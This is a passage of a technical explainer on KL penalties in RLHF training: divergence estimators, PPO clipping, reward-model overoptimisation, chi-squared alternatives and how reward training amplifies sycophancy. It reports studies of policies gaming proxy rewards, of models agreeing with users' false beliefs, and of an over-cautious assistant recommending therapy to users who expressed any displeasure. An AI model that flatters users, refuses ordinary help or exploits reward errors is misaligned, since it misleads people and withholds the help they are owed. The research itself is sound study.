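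In the two-response example from the first section, the reference model gives A and B probabilities of 0.5 each, the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and the true divergence is 0.368 nats.

| | Value if the sample is A | Value if the sample is B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 |
| $k_2$ | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 |
| $k_3$ | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 |

Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the two distributions almost coincided, with a true divergence of 0.005, the standard deviation of $k_1$ was 20 times the true divergence, compared with 1.42 times for $k_2$ and $k_3$. The average of $k_2$ was off by only 0.2%. When the distributions were further apart, with a divergence of 0.5, $k_2$'s average was 25% too high and $k_3$'s standard deviation was only slightly smaller than $k_1$'s.

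Schulman concluded that $k_3$ looked strictly better than $k_2$. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), InstructGPT was trained with $k_1$ and the later DeepSeekMath model with $k_3$. The paper also lists an exact option, which sums the divergence over every token in the vocabulary instead of estimating it from the sampled token. This removes the sampling noise at each position, but the software has to keep tens of thousands of probabilities per token from each model, and the preceding text is still sampled.

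### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

A good estimate of the divergence can still give a poor training signal. Training software adjusts the model's weights to reduce a number called the loss. It uses automatic differentiation to calculate the gradient, which gives the direction of the adjustment. Developers can subtract the estimated penalty from the reward and treat it as a fixed number, as InstructGPT's team did, or add it to the loss and differentiate it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from the company DeepSeek that judges each response against others to the same prompt, popularised the second method.

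The choice matters because changing the weights affects the divergence in two ways. It changes the estimate for a given response, and it changes how often the policy writes that response. For any estimator $k$ with the right average, the true gradient is

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla k\big]}_{\text{supplied by the loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[k\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]}_{\text{supplied by the reward}}.$$

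Adding $k$ to the loss gives only the left-hand part, because automatic differentiation cannot account for the sampling. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) works out the consequences and identifies the error in several open-source projects.

With $k_1$ in the loss, the gradient averages zero because the policy's probabilities always add up to 1, so the upward pushes on the sampled responses cancel out. The penalty then adds noise without holding the policy near the reference model. With $k_1$ in the reward, the right-hand part is the whole gradient and the penalty works as intended. Putting $k_2$ in the loss also gives the correct gradient for a single choice, even though its estimate of the divergence is wrong.

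With $k_3$ in the loss, the gradient belongs to the forward KL divergence instead of the reverse one. Tang and Munos note that the best policy then has a different form,

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)},$$

where $\lambda$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the false-belief example, this formula gives nonsense 91% at $\beta = 0.25$, where the tilted distribution gives it 0.005%. The forward divergence grows when the policy neglects things the reference model writes, and it barely registers new things the policy adds. A real run would have to stumble on the one-in-a-billion string before it could reinforce it, so 91% is where this penalty would eventually allow the policy to go and not a forecast for a short run. Applied token by token, moreover, $k_3$ only approximates the forward divergence, because the policy still writes the text before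 each token.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested the options on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained both on 7,500 maths problems with a verifiable reward, using values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1.

| Estimator | Placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | reward | correct | stable |
| $k_1$ | loss | zero | unstable in some runs |
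| $k_3$ | reward | wrong | partial or complete collapse |
| $k_3$ | loss | wrong | stable |

Of the two stable options, $k_1$ in the reward gave better models than $k_3$ in the loss. At $\beta = 0.05$, the Qwen model trained with $k_1$ in the reward scored 6% higher on maths, in relative terms, and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were not part of the training. The Llama model scored 16% higher on maths and 4% higher on the science questions. In another test, at $\beta = 0.1$, Shah and colleagues put the estimator in both the reward and the loss, which gives the correct gradient for either $k_1$ or $k_3$. With either estimator, this beat $k_3$ in the loss alone.

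Tang and Munos found much less difference in practice. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same kind of maths problems at $\beta = 0.001$, and it earned about the same reward for the same drift with $k_1$ in its correct form as with $k_3$ in the loss. They suggest that the forward and reverse divergences nearly coincide while the policy is close to the reference model. The difference was larger when they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model that it started far from. The correct gradient brought the smaller model close to the larger one, while $k_3$ made little progress. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because Shah and colleagues gave the penalty at least fifty times as much weight and measured test accuracy, while Tang and Munos plotted training reward against drift.

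We can learn little about flattery or fluency from either study, since both rewarded correct answers to maths problems. Shah and colleagues also measured entropy, which was lower with $k_1$ in the reward, the correct version, than with $k_3$ in the loss. They could not explain the difference in accuracy by the difference in entropy, but the lower entropy suggests that a correctly computed penalty does not necessarily leave a model with more variety. The penalty was not always worth using, even when its gradient was correct. Accuracy fell as $\beta$ rose, and in a test on predicting what computer code would do, the run without any penalty did best. The penalty helped more in asynchronous training, where the policy learns from responses that an older version of it wrote. These runs became unstable without a penalty, and both $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ in the loss steadied them.

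*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) tested all three estimators in the loss on diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it from left to right. With $k_1$ the estimated divergence fell sharply below zero, and with $k_3$ the gradients spiked, but $k_2$ was stable. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects $k_3$ by multiplying each estimate by the token's probability under the current policy, divided by its probability when it was sampled. Differentiating that ratio supplies the part of the gradient that the loss normally leaves out. The paper reports that the uncorrected version can put almost unlimited weight on tokens whose probability under the policy has fallen far below their probability under the reference model, and that the resulting noise makes training unstable and degrades the text.

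### Setting the coefficient

Ziegler and colleagues found that two runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds could end up at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust $\beta$ during training:

$$e_t = \min\!\Big(0.2,\; \max\!\Big(-0.2,\; \frac{D_t}{D^*} - 1\Big)\Big), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = (1 + 0.1\,e_t)\,\beta_t.$$

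Here $D_t$ is the current divergence, $D^*$ is the target, and $e_t$ is the relative error, which the controller clips to between −0.2 and 0.2. If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 11, the error is 0.1 and $\beta$ rises by 1%. At 15 nats, the controller clips the error from 0.5 to 0.2, so $\beta$ rises by 2%. Because no adjustment can exceed 2%, doubling $\beta$ takes at least 35 of them. When the divergence is below the target, $\beta$ falls, which lets the policy move further from the reference model.

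A target controls the amount of drift but not its direction. In the false-belief example, a policy that agreed with the user every time would have moved 0.92 nats from the reference model, and a controller with a target of 10 nats would then lower $\beta$.

For summarisation, Ziegler and colleagues used fixed coefficients of 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. Lambert reports that practitioners have since returned to small fixed values, or to no penalty at all in many recipes with verifiable rewards. Open-instruct, a public training codebase, uses 0.05, while several of the experiments described earlier used between 0.001 and 0.01. The DeepSeek-V3.2 team varies the penalty's strength by subject and found that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics.

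Comparing these numbers directly is risky, because the tilted distribution depends only on $r/\beta$. A team that multiplies all its rewards by ten must also multiply $\beta$ by ten to get the same distribution. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their learned rewards so that the reference model's responses had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so their coefficients are in units of the reward's standard deviation across those responses. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one is on a different scale, so a $\beta$ of 0.05 does not have the same effect there.

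### PPO's limit on each update

PPO has a restraint of its own, which is easy to confuse with the KL penalty. After the policy writes a batch of responses, the algorithm keeps a record of the probabilities it used, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and makes several updates to the weights. For each token it calculates

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

and maximises

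$$\min\big(w A,\; \operatorname{clip}(w,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where $A$ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better than expected the token turned out. Once $w$ leaves the permitted range in the direction that $A$ favours, moving further earns nothing. GRPO uses the same rule. DeepSeek-V3.2's objective contains both restraints, with the clip measured against $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and a separate KL penalty measured against $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

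Unlike the frozen reference model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is updated each round. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token that starts with a probability of 0.10 can rise to about 0.12 in one round and 0.144 in the next. After twelve rounds it could reach 0.89 without any round exceeding the limit. Even a token that starts at one in a billion could become nearly certain in about 114 rounds. A limit on each update can stop a sudden breakdown, as it did for the code-writing model Kevin, but it does not prevent steady drift. The KL penalty penalizes the policy's total distance from the reference model, however slowly that distance built up.

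One variant of PPO replaces the clip with its own KL penalty, which is easily confused with the penalty towards the reference model. PPO's penalty measures the divergence from the previous policy, and the original version doubled or halved the coefficient to keep that divergence near a target. Brown and colleagues write out an objective that includes both penalties, each with its own coefficient. Only the penalty towards the fixed reference model produces a tilted version of the reference distribution.

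### The cost of a second model

The KL penalty requires a second model, whereas PPO's limit requires only the probabilities recorded when the policy generated the responses. At two bytes per parameter, a reference model with 8 billion parameters occupies 16 gigabytes of memory, and one with 70 billion occupies 140, more than fits on one of the 80-gigabyte processors that Shah and colleagues used. The reference model takes less memory than the policy because training never updates it and so stores no gradients for it. It also adds computing time, since every sampled response must pass through it once, although this is much faster than generating the response token by token. Shah and colleagues mention memory use as one reason some developers have dropped the penalty.

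## How far a model can drift before quality falls

Developers can choose a penalty coefficient or a target divergence, but they can't tell from either setting how much drift is too much. As training moves a policy away from the reference model, the reward model's score usually keeps rising, while the quality of the responses, as judged by people, rises at first and then falls. Developers don't see this fall in ordinary training, because measuring it means paying people to judge responses from many versions of the model.

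In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisation policies against an early version of their reward model, each with a different $\beta$. They asked labellers to compare the results with summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, people's preference for them fell further below what the reward model predicted, until the model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences.

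The paper prints samples from a policy that had drifted 250 nats from the reference model. For a summary of about 48 tokens, that is roughly 5 nats per token, so the policy typically gave each token about 150 times the probability that the reference model did. It summarized a post about a broken fridge as "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Summaries of posts about a lazy employee and a would-be gymnast used almost the same template, including the misspellings, and most ended by begging for help. The policy had lost both fluency and variety, although a reader could still roughly tell what each post was about.

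The begging may reflect a flaw in the reward model. The team tested later reward models on posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice. When they added "What should I do?" to a good summary, a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the altered version higher about two-thirds of the time. A 6.7-billion-parameter model did so about a quarter of the time.

### A reward model in place of people

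Human judgements cost too much to repeat for every model size and setting. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. This "gold" model compared pairs of responses to produce 100,000 labels. The team kept a tenth of the labels for testing and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies. The gold model's score defines quality in this setup, so they could measure quality at any point in training.

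The experiments used either PPO, with no KL penalty in most runs, or best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it still produces a new distribution over responses, and there is a simple formula for how far that distribution diverges from the original model's.

To derive it, rank all the model's possible responses by score and let $u$ be the share of samples that would score lower than a given response. For a single sample, every value of $u$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The best of $n$ samples has density $n u^{n-1}$, which favours values near 1. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

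$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{bon}} = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

because $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ for the best of $n$. For $n = 16$ this gives $2.773 - 0.938 = 1.835$ nats. Reaching 5.9 nats takes 1,000 samples, and reaching 10 takes about 60,000. The formula assumes that no two samples tie, so the true divergence is smaller for a model that often repeats itself.

The paper gives the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" as an example. With $n = 10$, a 12-million-parameter proxy chose the correct answer, "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With $n$ between 100 and 1,000, it chose a sentence about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, and the gold score fell to −0.34. With $n = 30{,}000$, it chose a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the correct answer. The gold model makes mistakes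 too, and the experiments cannot detect errors that it shares with the proxies.

### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score followed a smooth curve in $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(a_{\text{bon}} - b_{\text{bon}}\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a_{\text{RL}} - b_{\text{RL}}\log d).$$

A score of zero is the original model's average. The coefficient $a$ describes the early improvement, and $b$ describes how strongly overoptimisation counteracts it. The score peaks where its derivative is zero, at $d = a/(2b)$ for best-of-n sampling and $d = e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning.

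For reinforcement learning with invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the gold score peaks at $d \approx 4.48$, a KL divergence of about 20 nats, with a gain of 1.79. It then declines slowly, returning to the original model's level at about 148 nats. Overshooting the peak by a few nats would therefore lose little, but a developer who never checked for a decline could end up with a model no better than the original, even though its proxy score had improved throughout.

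The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold when the divergence is very close to zero, because its slope would be infinite there. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so they could be optimised further before quality fell. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, and those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a better level, and both peaked at nearly the same divergence.

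Reinforcement learning diverged far more from the reference model than best-of-n sampling did for the same improvement. Stiennon and colleagues had also found that when their PPO and best-of-n policies earned the same average reward, labellers judged the summaries about equally good, although the PPO policy had drifted further. A safe limit in nats for one method therefore can't be used to set the limit for the other.

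### Why the score rises steadily and quality does not

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic assistants with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They found that the reward model's score rose almost linearly with the square root of the KL divergence. Their explanation is that a small change in the policy changes the average reward in proportion to its size, but changes the divergence in proportion to its size squared.

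The tilted distribution makes this precise in one case. If rewards are normally distributed across the reference model's responses, with standard deviation $s$, the tilt raises the average reward by $s^2/\beta$ and costs $s^2/2\beta^2$ nats. Eliminating $\beta$ gives

$$\text{gain in reward} = s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

If reward is normally distributed across the reference model's outputs, raising the mean reward by two standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least two nats from the reference model, and raising it by four requires at least eight. The policy that reaches these minimums is the tilted distribution, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then normalizes.

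Random error in the proxy would make quality rise more slowly, but it wouldn't make quality fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting high scores then selects equally for quality and noise, so on average half of any gain in score is a gain in quality, however far training goes. Gao and colleagues conclude that the decline must have another cause, and they attribute it mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may reward length without limit. They had seen optimised policies write very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

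One remedy is to collect new comparisons as the policy moves. Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare responses from their latest policies, retrained the reward model on a mixture of old and new comparisons, and trained the policy again. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to one trained on the same number of comparisons from the original data. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts such a benefit. If $k$ rounds each cover an equal share of the distance $d$, and the coefficients stay the same, the final gold score is $b_{\text{RL}}\,d\log k$ higher than if one round covered the whole distance.

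### The penalty against early stopping

Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty affected quality much like stopping an unpenalised run early. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter policies against a proxy of the same size, using a range of penalty coefficients. At any given divergence, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores than the unpenalised one, but their gold scores were no better. A stronger penalty only made the run settle at a smaller divergence. The team set the penalty to zero in all its other reinforcement learning experiments.

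This result is less surprising given that the penalised objective favours the most proxy reward per nat of drift and contains no term for true quality. If a policy earns more proxy reward at the same drift and the gold score is unchanged, the extra reward is all error. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also reads the result as showing that explicit penalties often change little compared with early stopping. But it notes that the higher proxy scores imply the penalised policies had learned something different, so the two methods could still generalise differently.

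Gao and colleagues warned that the finding might be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm. PPO's own limit on each update slowed the drift even in the runs without a penalty. They could not explain why this limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

Bai and colleagues also thought the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". Their coefficient was 0.001 and the divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty was typically less than 0.1 points of reward. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a 0.1-point advantage raises a response's chance of winning a comparison from 50% to 52.5%.

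*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the penalty as a typical part of training on human feedback. The penalty has practical advantages over early stopping. An unpenalised run keeps drifting until somebody stops it, whereas Gao and colleagues' more strongly penalised runs levelled off by themselves. Stopping at a fixed divergence could also end a run too soon. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a standard penalised run overshot its final divergence, then came back down as it converged.

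A moderate penalty may also steady training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the policy trained on it. Adding some penalty raised the rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality, though a second measure of agreement got worse. The paper attributes the higher correlation to more local and stable optimisation. However, a penalty coefficient of 0.5 could make training collapse.

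Real projects have no gold score to show developers when to stop training or which $\beta$ is right. Bai and colleagues tried a partial substitute. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised the policy against one and scored it with the other. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the second model's score fell below the first's. This divergence is a sign of overoptimisation, but the check misses errors that both reward models share. If labellers in both halves favoured agreement, both models would reward flattery and the check would not detect it.

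Later experiments also found that the penalty limits overoptimisation, but that a large penalty lowers quality. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' setup with open models. They used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold model and, in their more realistic runs, proxies trained on comparisons with 25% of the labels deliberately wrong. With a single proxy, eliminating overoptimisation required a penalty coefficient of 0.2, which markedly lowered the gold score. They then trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds, and used either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a deduction for disagreement. With either method, a coefficient of 0.01 was enough and did not notably lower the gold score, so most of the protection came from a reward that was harder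 to exploit.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) compared language models trained with and without a KL penalty, using a larger reward model to measure quality. The starting model scored 16.37. At the end of training, the unpenalised policy scored 9.16 and the policy with the best KL coefficient scored 16.81. The penalty prevented a large loss of quality and allowed a modest improvement. However, the unpenalised run went on too long, so the comparison does not rule out that stopping it earlier would have worked as well.

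Small differences between the two methods would be hard to detect. When Brown and colleagues varied the coefficient, the final reward-model score did not even rise consistently with drift, which they attributed to noise in training. Gao and colleagues' result is still the most direct comparison, but it comes from one model family with mostly default settings.

### Rare responses with enormous scores

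The square-root rule suggests that a small divergence can produce only a small gain in reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that a small divergence can produce a large gain when the reward has heavy tails, meaning that the probability of extreme scores falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

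Suppose that, under the reference model, the probability of a response scoring above $t$ is $t^{-3}$. Scores above a million then have a probability of $10^{-18}$. Now let a policy produce such responses once in every 10,000 replies and otherwise behave like the reference model. Those rare replies alone add at least 100 points to its average reward. The divergence is approximately

$$10^{-4}\,\ln\frac{10^{-4}}{10^{-18}} \approx 0.003 \text{ nats.}$$

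If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same drift could add at most 0.08 points. As the threshold rises further, the possible gain in reward grows without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero. If the enormous scores come from errors in the reward model, the average quality of the replies hardly changes, because 9,999 in 10,000 are the same as before.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty can let true quality grow without limit. This holds if the reward model's errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, and if quality has light tails but no upper limit. To see whether real reward models have light tails, the team examined the scores that two open ones gave to tens of thousands of sequences. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails, and one was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring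 text also found no way to raise the reward much with little drift. Including the search's best result in 1% of replies would have meant a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference model and raised the average reward by less than 0.03 points.

This limited evidence therefore suggests that current reward models do not create a risk of the disaster in the theorem. That disaster also cannot easily explain the peak that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the independence assumption fails in that case, because features that earn undeserved reward also make responses worse. A bounded reward would rule out the heavy-tailed case, but it could introduce errors where very large values are real, as in stock trading.

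### Chi-squared divergence

Laidlaw and colleagues propose replacing the KL divergence with one that penalises rare responses more heavily, the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1\right].$$

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself. The policy in the heavy-tailed example has a KL divergence of 0.003 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about ten billion.

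Chi-squared also comes with a guarantee. Let $\kappa$ be the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward across the reference model's responses, and measure the gain in each reward in its own standard deviations. Then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\kappa}\Big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 standard deviation at a chi-squared divergence of 1 means that true reward must rise by at least $(1 - 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5$ standard deviations. At a divergence of 4, the same proxy gain would give a lower bound of −0.25, so the policy might be worse than the reference model. The guarantee holds even if the proxy is badly wrong about strange responses, because it requires only a correlation on ordinary ones.

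The practical advantage is less clear. In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment, the best chi-squared penalty reached a median true reward of 16.94, against 16.81 for the best KL penalty. The chi-squared runs were more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.07 across five random seeds against 0.27 for KL, but the difference in medians is small. Both results also use the best coefficient for each method, which a developer without access to the true reward would have to guess.

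The change would also do little about flattery. In the earlier false-belief example, a policy that always agrees with the user has a chi-squared divergence of only 1.5, compared with about a billion for a policy that always writes the nonsense string.

### What a limit in nats leaves out

A response can be very different from what the reference model usually writes and still be good, and the reward model may still judge it accurately. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a proxy reward model's choices matched a gold model's. They matched 75.9% of the time on responses made up entirely of tokens that the proxy's training data supported in context, and 58.1% of the time on responses containing unsupported tokens. The paper's method therefore penalises unsupported tokens directly and leaves the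 policy free to move among the rest, where a KL penalty would restrict it.

A single average can also hide opposite problems. At one stage, Bai and colleagues' assistants had trained too much on avoiding harm and too little on being helpful, so they gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues corrected this by using a larger share of prompts that called for helpfulness. A tighter limit on drift would have restrained both kinds of learning.

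Small changes can also build up when a model acts over many steps. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a simulated controller to give insulin to diabetic patients, using a proxy reward that put too much weight on the drug's cost. A policy was only slightly more likely than the reference to give a little less insulin at each step, but this eventually took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

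Gao and colleagues note that some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either reward, while "extremely small but well targeted perturbations" could alter its behaviour substantially. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write "do not" and "don't". A policy that always writes "don't" adds 0.69 nats of divergence at each such choice, or 6.9 nats over a response with ten of them, and few readers would care. Suppose also that one prompt in 1,000 asks about mixing two medicines, and the policy's probability of giving dangerous advice on those prompts rises from 1% to 99%. The divergence on those prompts is 4.5 nats, but the average over all prompts is 0.0045 nats.

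## Why reward training makes models more sycophantic

In the earlier example of a user with a false belief, the reward model scored agreement half a point above correction. Such a gap often starts with a slight preference for agreement among the people who compare responses. The reward model learns this preference from their choices, and training can then turn it into a strong tendency in the policy.

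### What labellers reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which Anthropic's crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The team then fitted what amounts to a Bradley–Terry model that scores each response by a weighted sum of its features. This model correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

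All else equal, no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was always among the most predictive features, although an authoritative tone sometimes counted for more. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred, and it conflicts with matching the user's views only when the user is wrong.

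Sharma and colleagues tested that conflict with 266 common misconceptions. They generated thousands of replies endorsing each one and used a reward model to pick the most convincing. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the selected replies above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to choose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up and were judging replies to somebody else's mistake, so some of their errors probably came from not knowing the answer rather than from wanting to hear agreement.

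The feature analysis does not distinguish sycophancy from agreeing with a user who is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated the two by using a language model to grade how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They applied this method to HH-RLHF, to votes by users of the public site Chatbot Arena, and to Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less, in percentage points.

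| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 10.6 | 8.6 | 1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | 14.5 | 14.2 | 4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | 14.7 | 19.6 | 3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | 3.4 | 23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the most common result was a tie. In HH-RLHF, the dataset Sharma and colleagues used, the preference for agreement was much weaker for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. This weakens the simple explanation that labellers like flattery. However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when a dataset contains many valid claims, labellers may have good reasons to prefer agreement, but a reward model may still learn a general association between agreement and reward. If the model cannot distinguish correct claims from mistaken ones, it would then give the same bonus to agreement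 with a mistake.

### From choices to scores

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically how a preference among labellers reaches the policy. They take a prompt in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the possible replies into those that agree ($A = 1$) and those that do not ($A = 0$), which for simplicity can be called corrections. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the labellers exactly, only comparisons between an agreeing reply $y_1$ and a correction $y_0$ determine which group scores higher on average. Shapira and colleagues summarise these mixed comparisons in one number:

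$$B = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right].$$

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the logarithm inside the brackets equals $r(y_1) - r(y_0)$, so $B$ is the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting. If every agreeing reply beats every correction 56% of the time, which is about the largest effect Sharma and colleagues found for any single feature, then $B$ is $\ln(0.56/0.44)$, or about 0.24 points.

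Agreeing replies can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average score. If nine in ten agreeing replies each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth wins only 1% of the time, agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall. But $B$ is $0.9 \times 0.405 - 0.1 \times 4.595$, or about −0.09, because a reply that almost always loses scores far below the correction. A few outrageously flattering replies in the data could therefore lower the average reward for agreement, even if labellers usually prefer milder flattery.

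Real reward models do not fit people's choices exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap in reward is at least

$$B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's average error in predicting mixed comparisons, and all the true and predicted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. If those probabilities stay between 10% and 90% and the average error is two percentage points, the deduction is 0.22. A labeller bias of 0.24 would only just be enough to guarantee a gap in favour of agreement. The proof therefore says little about small biases unless the reward model is very accurate, although a gap can still exist where the proof does not guarantee one.

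Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why labellers might favour agreement. They may find a supportive reply kinder, or they may share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies. Chatbot Arena works that way, and it has the largest preference for agreement with invalid moral claims in the table above. But the three datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, so this is only weak evidence for the second reason.

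### From scores to behaviour

The next step follows from the tilted distribution, the optimum of penalised training. Its rate of agreement is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A\,e^{r/\beta}]/Z$, with $Z = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{r/\beta}]$ as before. Subtracting the reference model's own rate, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A]$, gives

$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A\,e^{r/\beta}] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A]\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{r/\beta}]}{Z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(A,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z}.$$

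In the paper, $\beta$ is the reciprocal of the penalty coefficient. The covariance is positive when agreeing replies tend to have larger weights than corrections. Training makes the policy more sycophantic if the covariance is positive and less sycophantic if it is negative. The same formula works for any other trait, such as length or politeness.

For a yes-or-no trait the formula becomes simpler. Let $p$ be the reference model's rate of agreement, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing replies and its corrections. Then

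$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}, \qquad Z = p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0.$$

Equivalently, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the reference model agrees half the time and is zero when it always or never agrees. Shapira and colleagues conclude that training has almost no sycophancy to amplify when the reference model is very likely to answer correctly whatever the user believes.

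That protection weakens as $\beta$ falls. The table below shows how often the policy agrees if every agreeing reply scores half a point more than every correction.

| Reference model agrees | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.25$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 62% | 88% | 99% |
| 5% of the time | 8% | 28% | 89% |
| 1% of the time | 1.6% | 7% | 60% |

When the penalty is strong and the reference model rarely agrees with mistakes, the policy rarely agrees with them either. At a weaker penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of agreement rise 148-fold, so even a reference model that agrees in one reply out of a hundred leads to a policy that agrees most of the time.

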